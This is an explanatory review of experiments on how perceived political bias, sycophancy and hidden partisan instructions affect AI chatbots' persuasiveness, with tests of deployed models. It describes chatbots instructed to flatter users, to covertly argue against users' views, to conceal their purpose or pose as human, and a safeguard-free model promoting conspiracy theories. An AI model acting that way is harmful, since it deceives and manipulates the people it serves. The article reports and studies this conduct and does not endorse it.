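Neither study checked whether the answers were accurate, which matters most for judging whether users' trust was warranted. In the 2026 data, people who approved of an answer also tended to say that they trusted the AI and would use it again. The researchers take this as a sign that raising approval on both sides would raise trust on both sides. But the seven ratings were so closely correlated that they may largely reflect a single overall impression. They can't distinguish people who trusted an answer because it was reliable from people who trusted it because they liked it. Neither study measured anything after the ratings, so they can't show whether anyone learned something or changed their mind.

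Companies release new models every few months, and Hall told Harrison that running surveys on this scale regularly cost too much. Hall suggested surveying small groups and training models to predict their responses. Stray and colleagues propose something similar, using simulated participants, whom researchers would first check against the PARETO ratings. That check would be essential, because the simulated conservatives in Feroz and Kunst's headline experiment responded to edits that made no difference to real conservatives.

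## An experiment that told users the chatbot was biased

Westwood's and Stray's teams hid the models' names, so people judged only the text. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instead gave everyone the same chatbot with the same instructions, and changed only what they told people about its politics beforehand. They also measured whether people changed their minds.

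### Six economic beliefs and one chatbot

The experiment ran online from December 17, 2025 to January 4, 2026. The 2,144 participants were Americans whom the researchers had recruited through Prolific, with quotas for party, age and sex. Each of them held at least one of six beliefs that conflict with the consensus among mainstream economists:

- The federal government should cut its spending in hard times, as a household does.
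- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes means one less job for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Such beliefs are common. Of the 2,414 people in the initial pool, 93% held at least one.

For each topic, participants chose between the misconception and a statement closer to the economists' view, then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Only people who agreed at least moderately with a misconception discussed it. They answered the same questions again after the conversation, and anyone who had switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

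The chatbot was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and the conversation lasted three rounds. The researchers instructed it to persuade the participant to adopt the economists' view, using whatever arguments and tone would work best, but without making up evidence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a preprint from February 2026, gives the full instructions, which also told the model to try to pass as human. This is unlikely to have fooled many participants, since they already knew they would be talking to ChatGPT.

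The researchers' word "misconception" fits some of the six beliefs better than others. Whether tax cuts pay for themselves is a question of fact, but whether the government should cut spending in a crisis depends partly on what people want from a government. The experiment therefore measured movement towards the economists' consensus, which isn't always the same as correcting an error.

### Four messages

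Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups.

- **No message:** participants saw only a waiting screen.
- **General warning:** they read that no AI system can be perfectly neutral and that they should treat its answers as helpful tools, not as the final word on contested issues.
- **Out-party warning:** they read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media and universities, and Democrats about right-leaning material from cable news and X.
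- **Out-party warning with facts about Sam Altman:** they read a similar warning, plus facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive.

Republicans in the last group learned that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. They also saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party. They also saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House.

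These facts about Altman were true, and both photographs were real. But the researchers picked different facts for each party, so Republicans and Democrats came away with opposite impressions of the same company. At the end, the researchers told all participants that research on the direction of AI bias was still inconclusive.

Without a message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. After either out-party warning, more people in both parties said so, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

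### How much persuasion the warnings removed

| Message | Average fall in agreement (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General warning | about 1.17 | about 2% |
| Out-party warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Out-party warning with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The percentages compare each group's fall with that of the group that saw no message. For the strongest warning,

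(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 0.28

The 95% confidence interval for this loss runs from 16% to 40%. For the out-party warning that didn't mention Altman, the interval runs from 9% to 35%. The intervals overlap so much that the facts about Altman may have added little to the warning's effect.

The warning also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among those who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of people who saw no message ended up either not agreeing with it at all or choosing the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% of people who saw the strongest warning.

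The 28% may be slightly too low. All four groups talked to the chatbot about their misconception, so nobody knows how far agreement would have fallen without that conversation. It would probably have fallen somewhat, because people who give a high answer once tend to give a lower one the next time. If this accounted for 0.2 points of each group's fall, the chatbot's real effect would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.66 points, a loss of 34%.

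Even so, people who had just read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and had seen OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from the other party, changed their views almost three-quarters as much as people who had read nothing. Many of them must have found some of the arguments good despite doubting the source.

The strongest warning affected trust less than it affected beliefs. It lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations, and willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's own opinions by 0.20. Agreement with the misconception after the conversation was 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the group without a message. A survey that asked only about trust would therefore have understated the warning's effect on beliefs.

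The warning had a larger effect on Democrats than on Republicans, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40). The groups were too small to reveal anything but a large difference, so the parties may still react differently. The effect also didn't vary significantly with how strongly people identified with their party, how much they trusted AI beforehand or how much they said they knew about the topic.

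### Why the general warning did so little

The general warning was mild, and much of it was reassuring. It described ChatGPT's training data as diverse and stated that companies use various techniques to reduce bias. Someone who read it carefully might have trusted the chatbot more. The table therefore doesn't establish that only partisan warnings work.

A blunter general warning had a much larger effect. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a warning that people can prompt language models to "persuade or manipulate" and that a model may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced persuasion by about half, although it didn't mention either party.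 Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

That warning also lowered people's trust in AI by less than one point on a 100-point scale. By contrast, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people, in which a message meant to discredit AI as a source lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. Trust in AI and the influence of a particular AI text can evidently change separately.

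Warnings can also fail altogether. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI assistant suggested how to finish their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the writers' attitudes moved towards it. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect. Suggested phrases are harder to argue against than a chatbot's open arguments because they become part of the writer's own text, and most of these writers didn't notice that the suggestions were biased.

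### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison considered three ways a warning might weaken persuasion. People might put less effort into the conversation, dismiss what the chatbot told them, or argue against it. To find out which had happened, the researchers analysed 2,010 of the conversations.

They counted the participants' words as a measure of effort. To measure argumentativeness, they had another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, read two conversations at a time and pick the one in which the person argued more. They paired each conversation at random with 30 others, so that each took part in about 60 comparisons. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model then turned the results into a score for every participant, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a measure of skill. If two participants have scores *a* and *b*,

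chance that the model picks the first as more argumentative = *eᵃ* ÷ (*eᵃ* + *eᵇ*)

With equal scores, the chance is 50%. The researchers scored dismissiveness in the same way.

After the strongest warning, people wrote and argued more. They showed little sign of having become more dismissive, although the researchers consider that measure less reliable. People who had decided to ignore a biased chatbot would probably have written less. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the pattern best fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend a view because a source on the other side has attacked it.

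The transcripts are good evidence that users didn't disengage, but weaker evidence that they had partisan motives. If party loyalty were the cause, the strongest partisans should have reacted most, but they didn't react significantly more than others. Someone with no loyalty to either party might also question a source more closely after reading that it is one-sided.

People also argue back when nobody has mentioned a party. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot promoting a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without a label, the chatbot raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no difference, since nearly everyone already knew it was AI. But when people could read the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction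 to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points.

These participants reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, and they sent it slightly more messages than people who had seen no label (3.4 versus 3.0). They had learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but not that it belonged to the other side. The Americans in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment may have reacted the same way, taking the talk of bias as a warning that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

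### Measuring beliefs about neutrality and changing them

Natasha Goel, a doctoral researcher at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues had already studied whether ChatGPT persuades people because they consider it neutral. In their experiment, reported in *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief had up to five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told each person that they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert, or a fellow participant who disagreed with them.

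The conversations made people in all three groups less certain, and 29% switched to the accurate belief. People who thought they were talking to an expert changed their views the most, while those who thought they were talking to ChatGPT changed theirs no more than those who thought they were talking to a fellow participant. ChatGPT was also not significantly more persuasive to people who saw AI as objective. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) concluded that the content may matter more than the supposed source. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that such conversations change people's beliefs even when they think the AI is human.

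Goel and colleagues measured beliefs about neutrality without changing them, which may explain why their result seems to contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison's. People who consider AI objective differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences could hide an effect of that belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that people who trusted AI more were easier for a chatbot to persuade, while people who used it often were harder. If people who see AI as objective also tend to use it often, these two differences could cancel out.

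DiGiuseppe and Robison avoided this problem by randomly choosing who would read that ChatGPT was biased, so the groups were alike on average in trust, experience and everything else. But the warning may have changed more than how neutral ChatGPT seemed. A photograph of Altman with Trump could also make a Democrat angry or remind them of their party's position on taxes. The experiment shows the effect of the whole message, and perceived bias is the most likely reason for that effect but not the only possible one.

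Goel expected a similar result, writing in June 2025 that if particular groups came to trust AI less, its messages could lose influence with them, as expert advice has.

### From one session to everyday use

The 28% comes from a single short conversation that began moments after the warning. The effect of an accusation heard months ago might have faded by the time people open ChatGPT, or repetition might have made it stronger. The warning also came from researchers and had a calm tone. A politician's attack on "woke AI" might persuade that politician's supporters more and everyone else less.

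Earlier research suggests that the effect of partisanship on persuasion depends on the setting. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite experiments in which policy information was just as persuasive when people knew that their own party's leaders disagreed with it. They also cite an experiment by Kim on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law. When Kim first strengthened people's party loyalties and then presented the information rudely, the information's effect fell from 6 percentage points to 3. If disputes over AI companies become more bitter, a warning of bias could reduce a chatbot's influence by more than 28%.

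GPT-4.1 also had instructions to persuade, unlike the ordinary ChatGPT. An answer that sets out both sides gives a suspicious reader less to resist. But a reader looking for bias may find it there too, as research on hostile media perceptions would suggest. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one model with one set of instructions, so their experiment can't show which reaction a two-sided answer would get.

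The participants were also paid to take part and had to finish the conversation. In everyday life, someone who thinks a chatbot is biased can choose not to use it. The strongest warning made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions, and people can't learn from conversations they avoid. The total loss outside the experiment could therefore be larger than the loss within a conversation.

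### Perceived neutrality and false information

The chatbot in this experiment argued for the economists' view, so a warning that made people resist it also left more of them believing a misconception. But the warning didn't depend on the chatbot being right. If GPT-4.1 had instead argued that tax cuts pay for themselves, the same suspicion would probably have protected some people from being misled. A reputation for neutrality should make a chatbot more persuasive whether it is right or wrong.

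In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, and raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects.

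Participants' impressions of neutrality were a poor guide to the chatbot's accuracy in these two experiments, because they did not rate the misleading chatbot as more biased than the one that corrected them. In the first, their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation, compared with 0.37 after the correcting one. Participants could tell the difference to some extent, since they rated the correcting chatbot slightly better overall across all four experiments.

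No study in this research has yet warned some people of political bias and then had a chatbot mislead them. Orchinik and Rand came closest. Their chatbot argued against what each person already believed in most cases, so it pushed people in both directions on the same issues, and the warning reduced its influence overall. But the issues were contested questions with decent arguments on each side rather than false claims. The results were less encouraging in the experiments with a misleading article, where people's lower trust in AI gave them no significant protection.

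Changing a chatbot's instructions can target false claims more selectively than warning its users about bias. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to correct them stayed about the same. A warning that a chatbot leans left or right doesn't help users identify false arguments, so they may resist a sound argument about rent control as firmly as a false one.

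## Experiments that changed how the chatbot behaved

DiGiuseppe and Robison gave everyone the same chatbot and changed only what people believed about it. Other researchers have changed how the chatbot behaved, usually without telling users, making it flatter people, contradict them or lean towards one party. Because they wrote the chatbot's instructions, they knew which way it was supposed to lean and could check whether users noticed.

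### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared agreeable chatbots with challenging ones in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o. One version had instructions to affirm the participant's view on gun control, another had instructions to question that view and introduce other perspectives, and a third had no special instructions. The fourth talked about owning dogs and cats, as a baseline.

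*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. The shifts were small, but each followed a single brief conversation.

Participants tended to consider the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. Their judgment of the challenging one was reasonable, since it had instructions to argue against whatever they thought. But the agreeable chatbot had instructions to side with them just as consistently, and they didn't count that as bias. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control had compared their conversations with it, they would have found it backing opposite positions. Each of them saw only their own conversation, in which the chatbot's position seemed sensible.

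In the hostile media effect, opposing groups see different slants in the same broadcast. Here the text differed from person to person, and people seem to have judged its slant largely by whether it agreed with them.

The second experiment repeated the comparison with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, people consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and chose to talk to them. Stray and colleagues' readers had only slightly preferred an argument for their own side to a balanced answer, but they weren't offered a second chatbot. Rathje and colleagues let participants choose between chatbots, but the alternative to the agreeable one challenged their views. A chatbot that set out both sides might lose fewer users than one that challenged them.

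GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The experiment therefore shows the effect of sycophancy in a chatbot told to agree, but provides no evidence that the ordinary model of the time had the same effect on opinions about guns.

People also trust flattering chatbots on subjects that have nothing to do with politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In their three experiments, 2,405 people consulted AI about conflicts with others. After a single exchange with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted and preferred that model.

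### Separating facts from validation

A chatbot that agrees with someone usually tells them that their view is reasonable and gives facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues separated these two behaviors in their third experiment, which had 1,183 participants. Some participants got an agreeable chatbot that offered supporting facts, and others got one that only validated them. The researchers also split the challenging chatbot into a version that gave facts against the participant's view and a version that disagreed without giving any. They used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini so that the result wouldn't depend on one company's model.

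Iyer reports that people who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the challenging one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended on whether the chatbot validated them, not on whether it gave facts.

Removing the compliments from a chatbot's answers could therefore make them sound less sycophantic but leave users as entrenched as before, if the chatbot still chose facts to suit them. A warm chatbot that gave the facts on both sides might keep much of users' enjoyment without hardening their views, but no version in this experiment combined warmth with facts on both sides.

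Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that facts are what make an AI persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs under several sets of instructions, and it did far worse when it had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Removing the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference when the AI could still use facts and counterarguments, and belief fell by 11.6 points in that condition. Halving the length of the AI's replies did not reduce its effect either.

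Another version told people that the AI would try to persuade them. That didn't detectably weaken the effect either, but the estimate in *Just the Facts* is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5, on a normal effect of about 11. It therefore doesn't rule out a loss of about half, which is what Orchinik and Rand found with their warning.

### A hidden liberal or conservative lean

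*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots with a fixed political lean, unlike Rathje and colleagues' chatbots, which adapted to each person's opinion. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three were GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with the lean set by hidden text before each of the user's messages. Participants knew only that they would be talking to an AI.

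In the first task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, talked to the chatbot about them and gave their opinion again. Each participant got one topic that conservatives usually support (a unilateral foreign policy or covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end) and one that liberals usually support (multifamily housing or the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law). Most people used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% of opening messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of people wanted the chatbot's opinion.

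The researchers measured each person's change of opinion on a scale from −6 (a large liberal shift) to 6 (a large conservative shift). For each party they then estimated an effect *β* of talking to a biased chatbot instead of the neutral one. Their method, ordinal logistic regression, expresses *β* in logarithms, which convert to odds:

odds ratio = *eᵝ*

The table converts the published estimates to odds ratios, and an asterisk marks the statistically significant ones. A ratio of 2 means that a biased chatbot doubled the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction, and a ratio below 1 means a shift in the liberal direction.

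| Topic | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by conservatives | Democrats | 0.43* | 2.7* |
| Supported by conservatives | Republicans | 0.45* | 1.2 |
| Supported by liberals | Democrats | 1.0 | 4.2* |
| Supported by liberals | Republicans | 1.2 | 4.1* |

The chatbots shifted the views of people in both parties, including those whose party leaned the opposite way from the chatbot. The conservative chatbot didn't significantly shift Republicans' views on conservative topics, probably because many already agreed with it. On liberal topics, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both parties to the left.

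For the second task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They submitted a plan, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and made a final plan. This time 48% asked what the chatbot thought. The largest average changes, in percentage points of the budget, were among people whose chatbot leaned against their party:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
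|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Democrats moved money from schools and welfare to the police and veterans, while Republicans did roughly the opposite. Only four of these eight changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group: schools in both parties, veterans among Democrats and the police among Republicans. The pattern across all participants was much clearer than these individual changes.

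### Whether noticing the lean protected people

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the chatbot had been biased. Among those with a biased chatbot, 54% in each party said it probably or definitely had been. Random guessing would do almost as well. The researchers were interested only in bias that people missed, so the 54% doesn't show whether participants could tell a biased chatbot from the neutral one.

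People who noticed the bias shifted their views about as much as those who didn't, but this is weak evidence that noticing makes no difference. Only about 100 people noticed, too few to reveal a modest difference, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would. People the chatbot persuaded may also have been less likely to notice its bias because they had come to agree with it.

A warning reduced persuasion by 28% in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but recognising bias did not seem to help Fisher and colleagues' participants. Timing may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read the warning first and then argued more, while Fisher and colleagues' participants had to work out the lean, perhaps when the conversation was nearly over. People may also be reluctant to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants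 discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They argued less, and changed their minds more, if they thought their partner was an AI and not a person, because they saw little point in trying to persuade an AI. Goel and colleagues had found no such advantage for ChatGPT, but their participants were defending false or unsupported beliefs, which may have mattered more to them.

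Knowing about AI seemed to reduce the chatbot's influence slightly. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their views less on conservative topics, and the budget task gave two weaker hints of the same effect. But people rated their own knowledge, and those who rated it highly may have differed in other ways. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education based on this result, although they also describe it as a hypothesis for further research.

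The transcripts suggest why the political lean was hard to spot. The three chatbots did not differ significantly in their persuasive techniques, but they emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot wrote about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one wrote about equality and vulnerable residents. A reader can agree with each of these points and still not notice what was left out.

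### Eight weeks of covert argument

Fisher and colleagues had all participants discuss the chosen subjects and measured their opinions immediately afterwards. In everyday use, people may go weeks without mentioning a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot's hidden political lean under more realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

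Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had the unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a two-option policy question |
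|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about 11 times the effect of the covert arguments on the first measure and 21 times on the second. The measures can differ because a two-option question detects only people who switch sides, and a modest change in attitude can make many people switch if they start near the middle.

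Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, and conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Kalla had helped run two such experiments shortly before. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) studied 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. That result still describes what happens when people have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot, but most users may never have one.

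The small covert effect has at least two possible explanations. Hidden arguments may be weak, or people may rarely have raised the policy and so seen few of those arguments. If the second is true, a lean in every political answer could matter more than a lean on one policy. A person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar ballot measure the night before voting is also more like Fisher and colleagues' participants than like someone who already has a view on an issue and rarely discusses it.

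The effects of short conversations also fade, though not completely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a British study of chatbots told to persuade, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. The same model was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot changes opinions when nobody has told it to. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when instructed to argue a side, but ordinary informative conversations had no measurable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth finding. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations shifted opinions even without instructions to persuade. Speech could explain the difference.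 The choice of topic could too, since Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot shifted people's opinions on subjects they had barely heard of.

### Biased information about ranked-choice voting

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Many Americans know little about it, so it is a suitable topic for testing how AI search affects people who have not yet formed an opinion. The experiment independently varied whether the information in the AI's answers favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic.

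The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. Every participant got information slanted one way or the other, so the experiment measures the difference between the two versions but can't show how much either would have changed attitudes compared with a balanced account. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, validation without facts made no difference to how extreme people's attitudes were. The two studies therefore disagree slightly about sycophancy, but they agree that the choice of information matters more.

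People who believed that machines are objective were more susceptible to the slanted information, as the machine heuristic would predict. Their impression that the chatbot was neutral made them less guarded against its slant. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both the slant and the flattery.

Surprisingly, people who trusted AI more beforehand were less affected by the slant. Trusting AI therefore seems to be different from believing that machines are objective, since people who believed that were more affected. But the researchers didn't change anyone's trust, so a developer can't assume that raising it would make users harder to mislead.

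### A voter guide built on nonpartisan sources

The experiments above used chatbots with a deliberate political lean. Before the 2024 US election, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere built a chatbot voter guide designed to avoid one. It drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan online encyclopedia of American elections, rather than from the model's training data. The researchers tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. A comparison group used whichever source of election information they preferred.

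Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they had a stronger intention to vote and were less hostile towards supporters of the opposing party. They also chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely. A summary in *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that many American adults in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information, although concerns about accuracy and bias persisted.

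The closer match between policies and candidates is the most valuable of these results because it doesn't depend on how people felt about the guide. A slanted guide could have earned the same high ratings, but it would have been less likely to help both conservatives and liberals find candidates who shared their views. The softer feelings towards opponents are also encouraging, since they suggest that a chatbot can inform people about an election without making them angrier about it.

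The ratings are harder to interpret. People rated the guide after using it and could not know what it had left out. The comparison group could use any source, from newspapers to social media, so the benefits may have come from having a well-organised guide, with or without a chatbot. People who intend to vote also may not do so.

Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a similar experiment with a tighter comparison in *BallotBot*. In November 2024, they gave Californian voters information about three ballot measures through either a chatbot with access to the official state voter guide or the ordinary digital version of that guide. Both used the same source, so any difference had to come from the format. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions, but they found no clear effect on turnout or on which way people voted. That is close to the ideal result for a company that wants to inform voters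 without steering them.

### Declining to take a stance

A developer can also try to avoid slant by having the chatbot decline to take sides. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot worked partly this way. On the Political Compass questionnaire, it refused to take a stance on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative chatbot and none for the liberal one.

Although the chatbot declined to give opinions, it moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal position on multifamily housing and the Lacey Act. Most had only asked what the topics were, and a plain description of a law that protects wildlife may be enough to make it sound like a good idea. Refusing to give an opinion therefore doesn't make a chatbot's explanations neutral, and a questionnaire that counts refusals as neutral answers would miss this effect.

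The experiment doesn't show how users feel about a refusal, because the researchers compared the neutral chatbot only with biased ones and didn't vary how often it declined. Silver and Shaw's work on human speakers suggests that the wording of the refusal would matter.

A refusal can protect users when a chatbot is asked to mislead them. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories, so it had little chance to mislead anyone, whether or not people thought it was neutral. But refusing to explain a ballot measure can leave a voter uninformed, because they may have nowhere better to ask. The Stanford team plans to compare a nonpartisan voting assistant with leading models on accuracy, neutrality and the kinds of election questions each will answer.

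### Why feeling fairly treated proves little

The experiments conflict most over whether a chatbot can strengthen the views people already hold. Rathje and colleagues found that people became more extreme and more certain when a chatbot agreed with them. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which the AI was told either to strengthen or to weaken each person's view. The conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign of strengthening.

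Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports on an experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. A chatbot that backed the participant's own candidate again did little to strengthen their support, while one that backed Trump moved Harris voters almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Committed voters may already be near the top of such a scale, with more room to fall than to rise. The increases that Rathje and colleagues found were also only a few points. These results are better evidence that agreeable chatbots fail to moderate people's views than that they radicalise anyone.

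There is less dispute about how well people can judge a chatbot's behaviour. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots introduced as Democrats or Republicans were assigned to either agree or disagree with the participant. When the researchers asked 1,983 people whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed, 26.6% gave an answer that didn't match its assignment. The share who answered correctly ranged from 53.6% to 96.5% across the four conditions. Some chatbots may not have followed their assignments well, but judging whether a chatbot agrees is still much simpler than judging whether its answer left out the best argument for the other side.

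People also overestimate their ability to spot flattery. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a chatbot that helped people compare political parties before an election. Most respondents found it balanced, while 9.9% thought it portrayed some parties somewhat more favourably and 1.6% much more favourably. Interviewees found it trustworthy, few questioned its claims, and none could recall a specific falsehood or example of bias. They said they would have been suspicious of a chatbot that echoed their opinions and never disagreed. But when Rathje and colleagues gave people such a chatbot, the participants called it unbiased.

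## Tests of deployed chatbots and what they miss

Unlike Rathje's and Fisher's teams, researchers who test the ordinary ChatGPT or Grok didn't write the chatbot's instructions, and their results depend heavily on how they ask their questions. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, but in a modified version of the test, it did so in 16%. A user who says ChatGPT leans left could therefore be right about some uses and wrong about others.

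### The Washington Post test

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder reported the share of each model's answers that gave only the left-leaning side:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
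| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. Arya's 50% is surprising, because Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built the model on conservative principles. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including an exclusively right-leaning one on trans rights, but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered its right-leaning ones.

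The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, GPT-5.5 gave only the left's arguments on 24, both sides' arguments on five and only the right's arguments on one.

The Post told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. Thirty words is barely enough for one argument and a reason for it, so a model that would normally present both sides may have had to give only one. The results are still informative, because GPT-5.5 nearly always gave the left's argument. But they show only which argument the model gives when space is short, and few people ask ChatGPT for 30-word answers about politics.

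Some of the questions also had a "right-leaning" answer that most conservatives would reject. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini gave an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. This made its answer balanced by the Post's measure, but it could equally be an example of false balance.

### What the replication changed

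A published replication tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the unusual conditions step by step. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions dropped | 15.8% | 0% |

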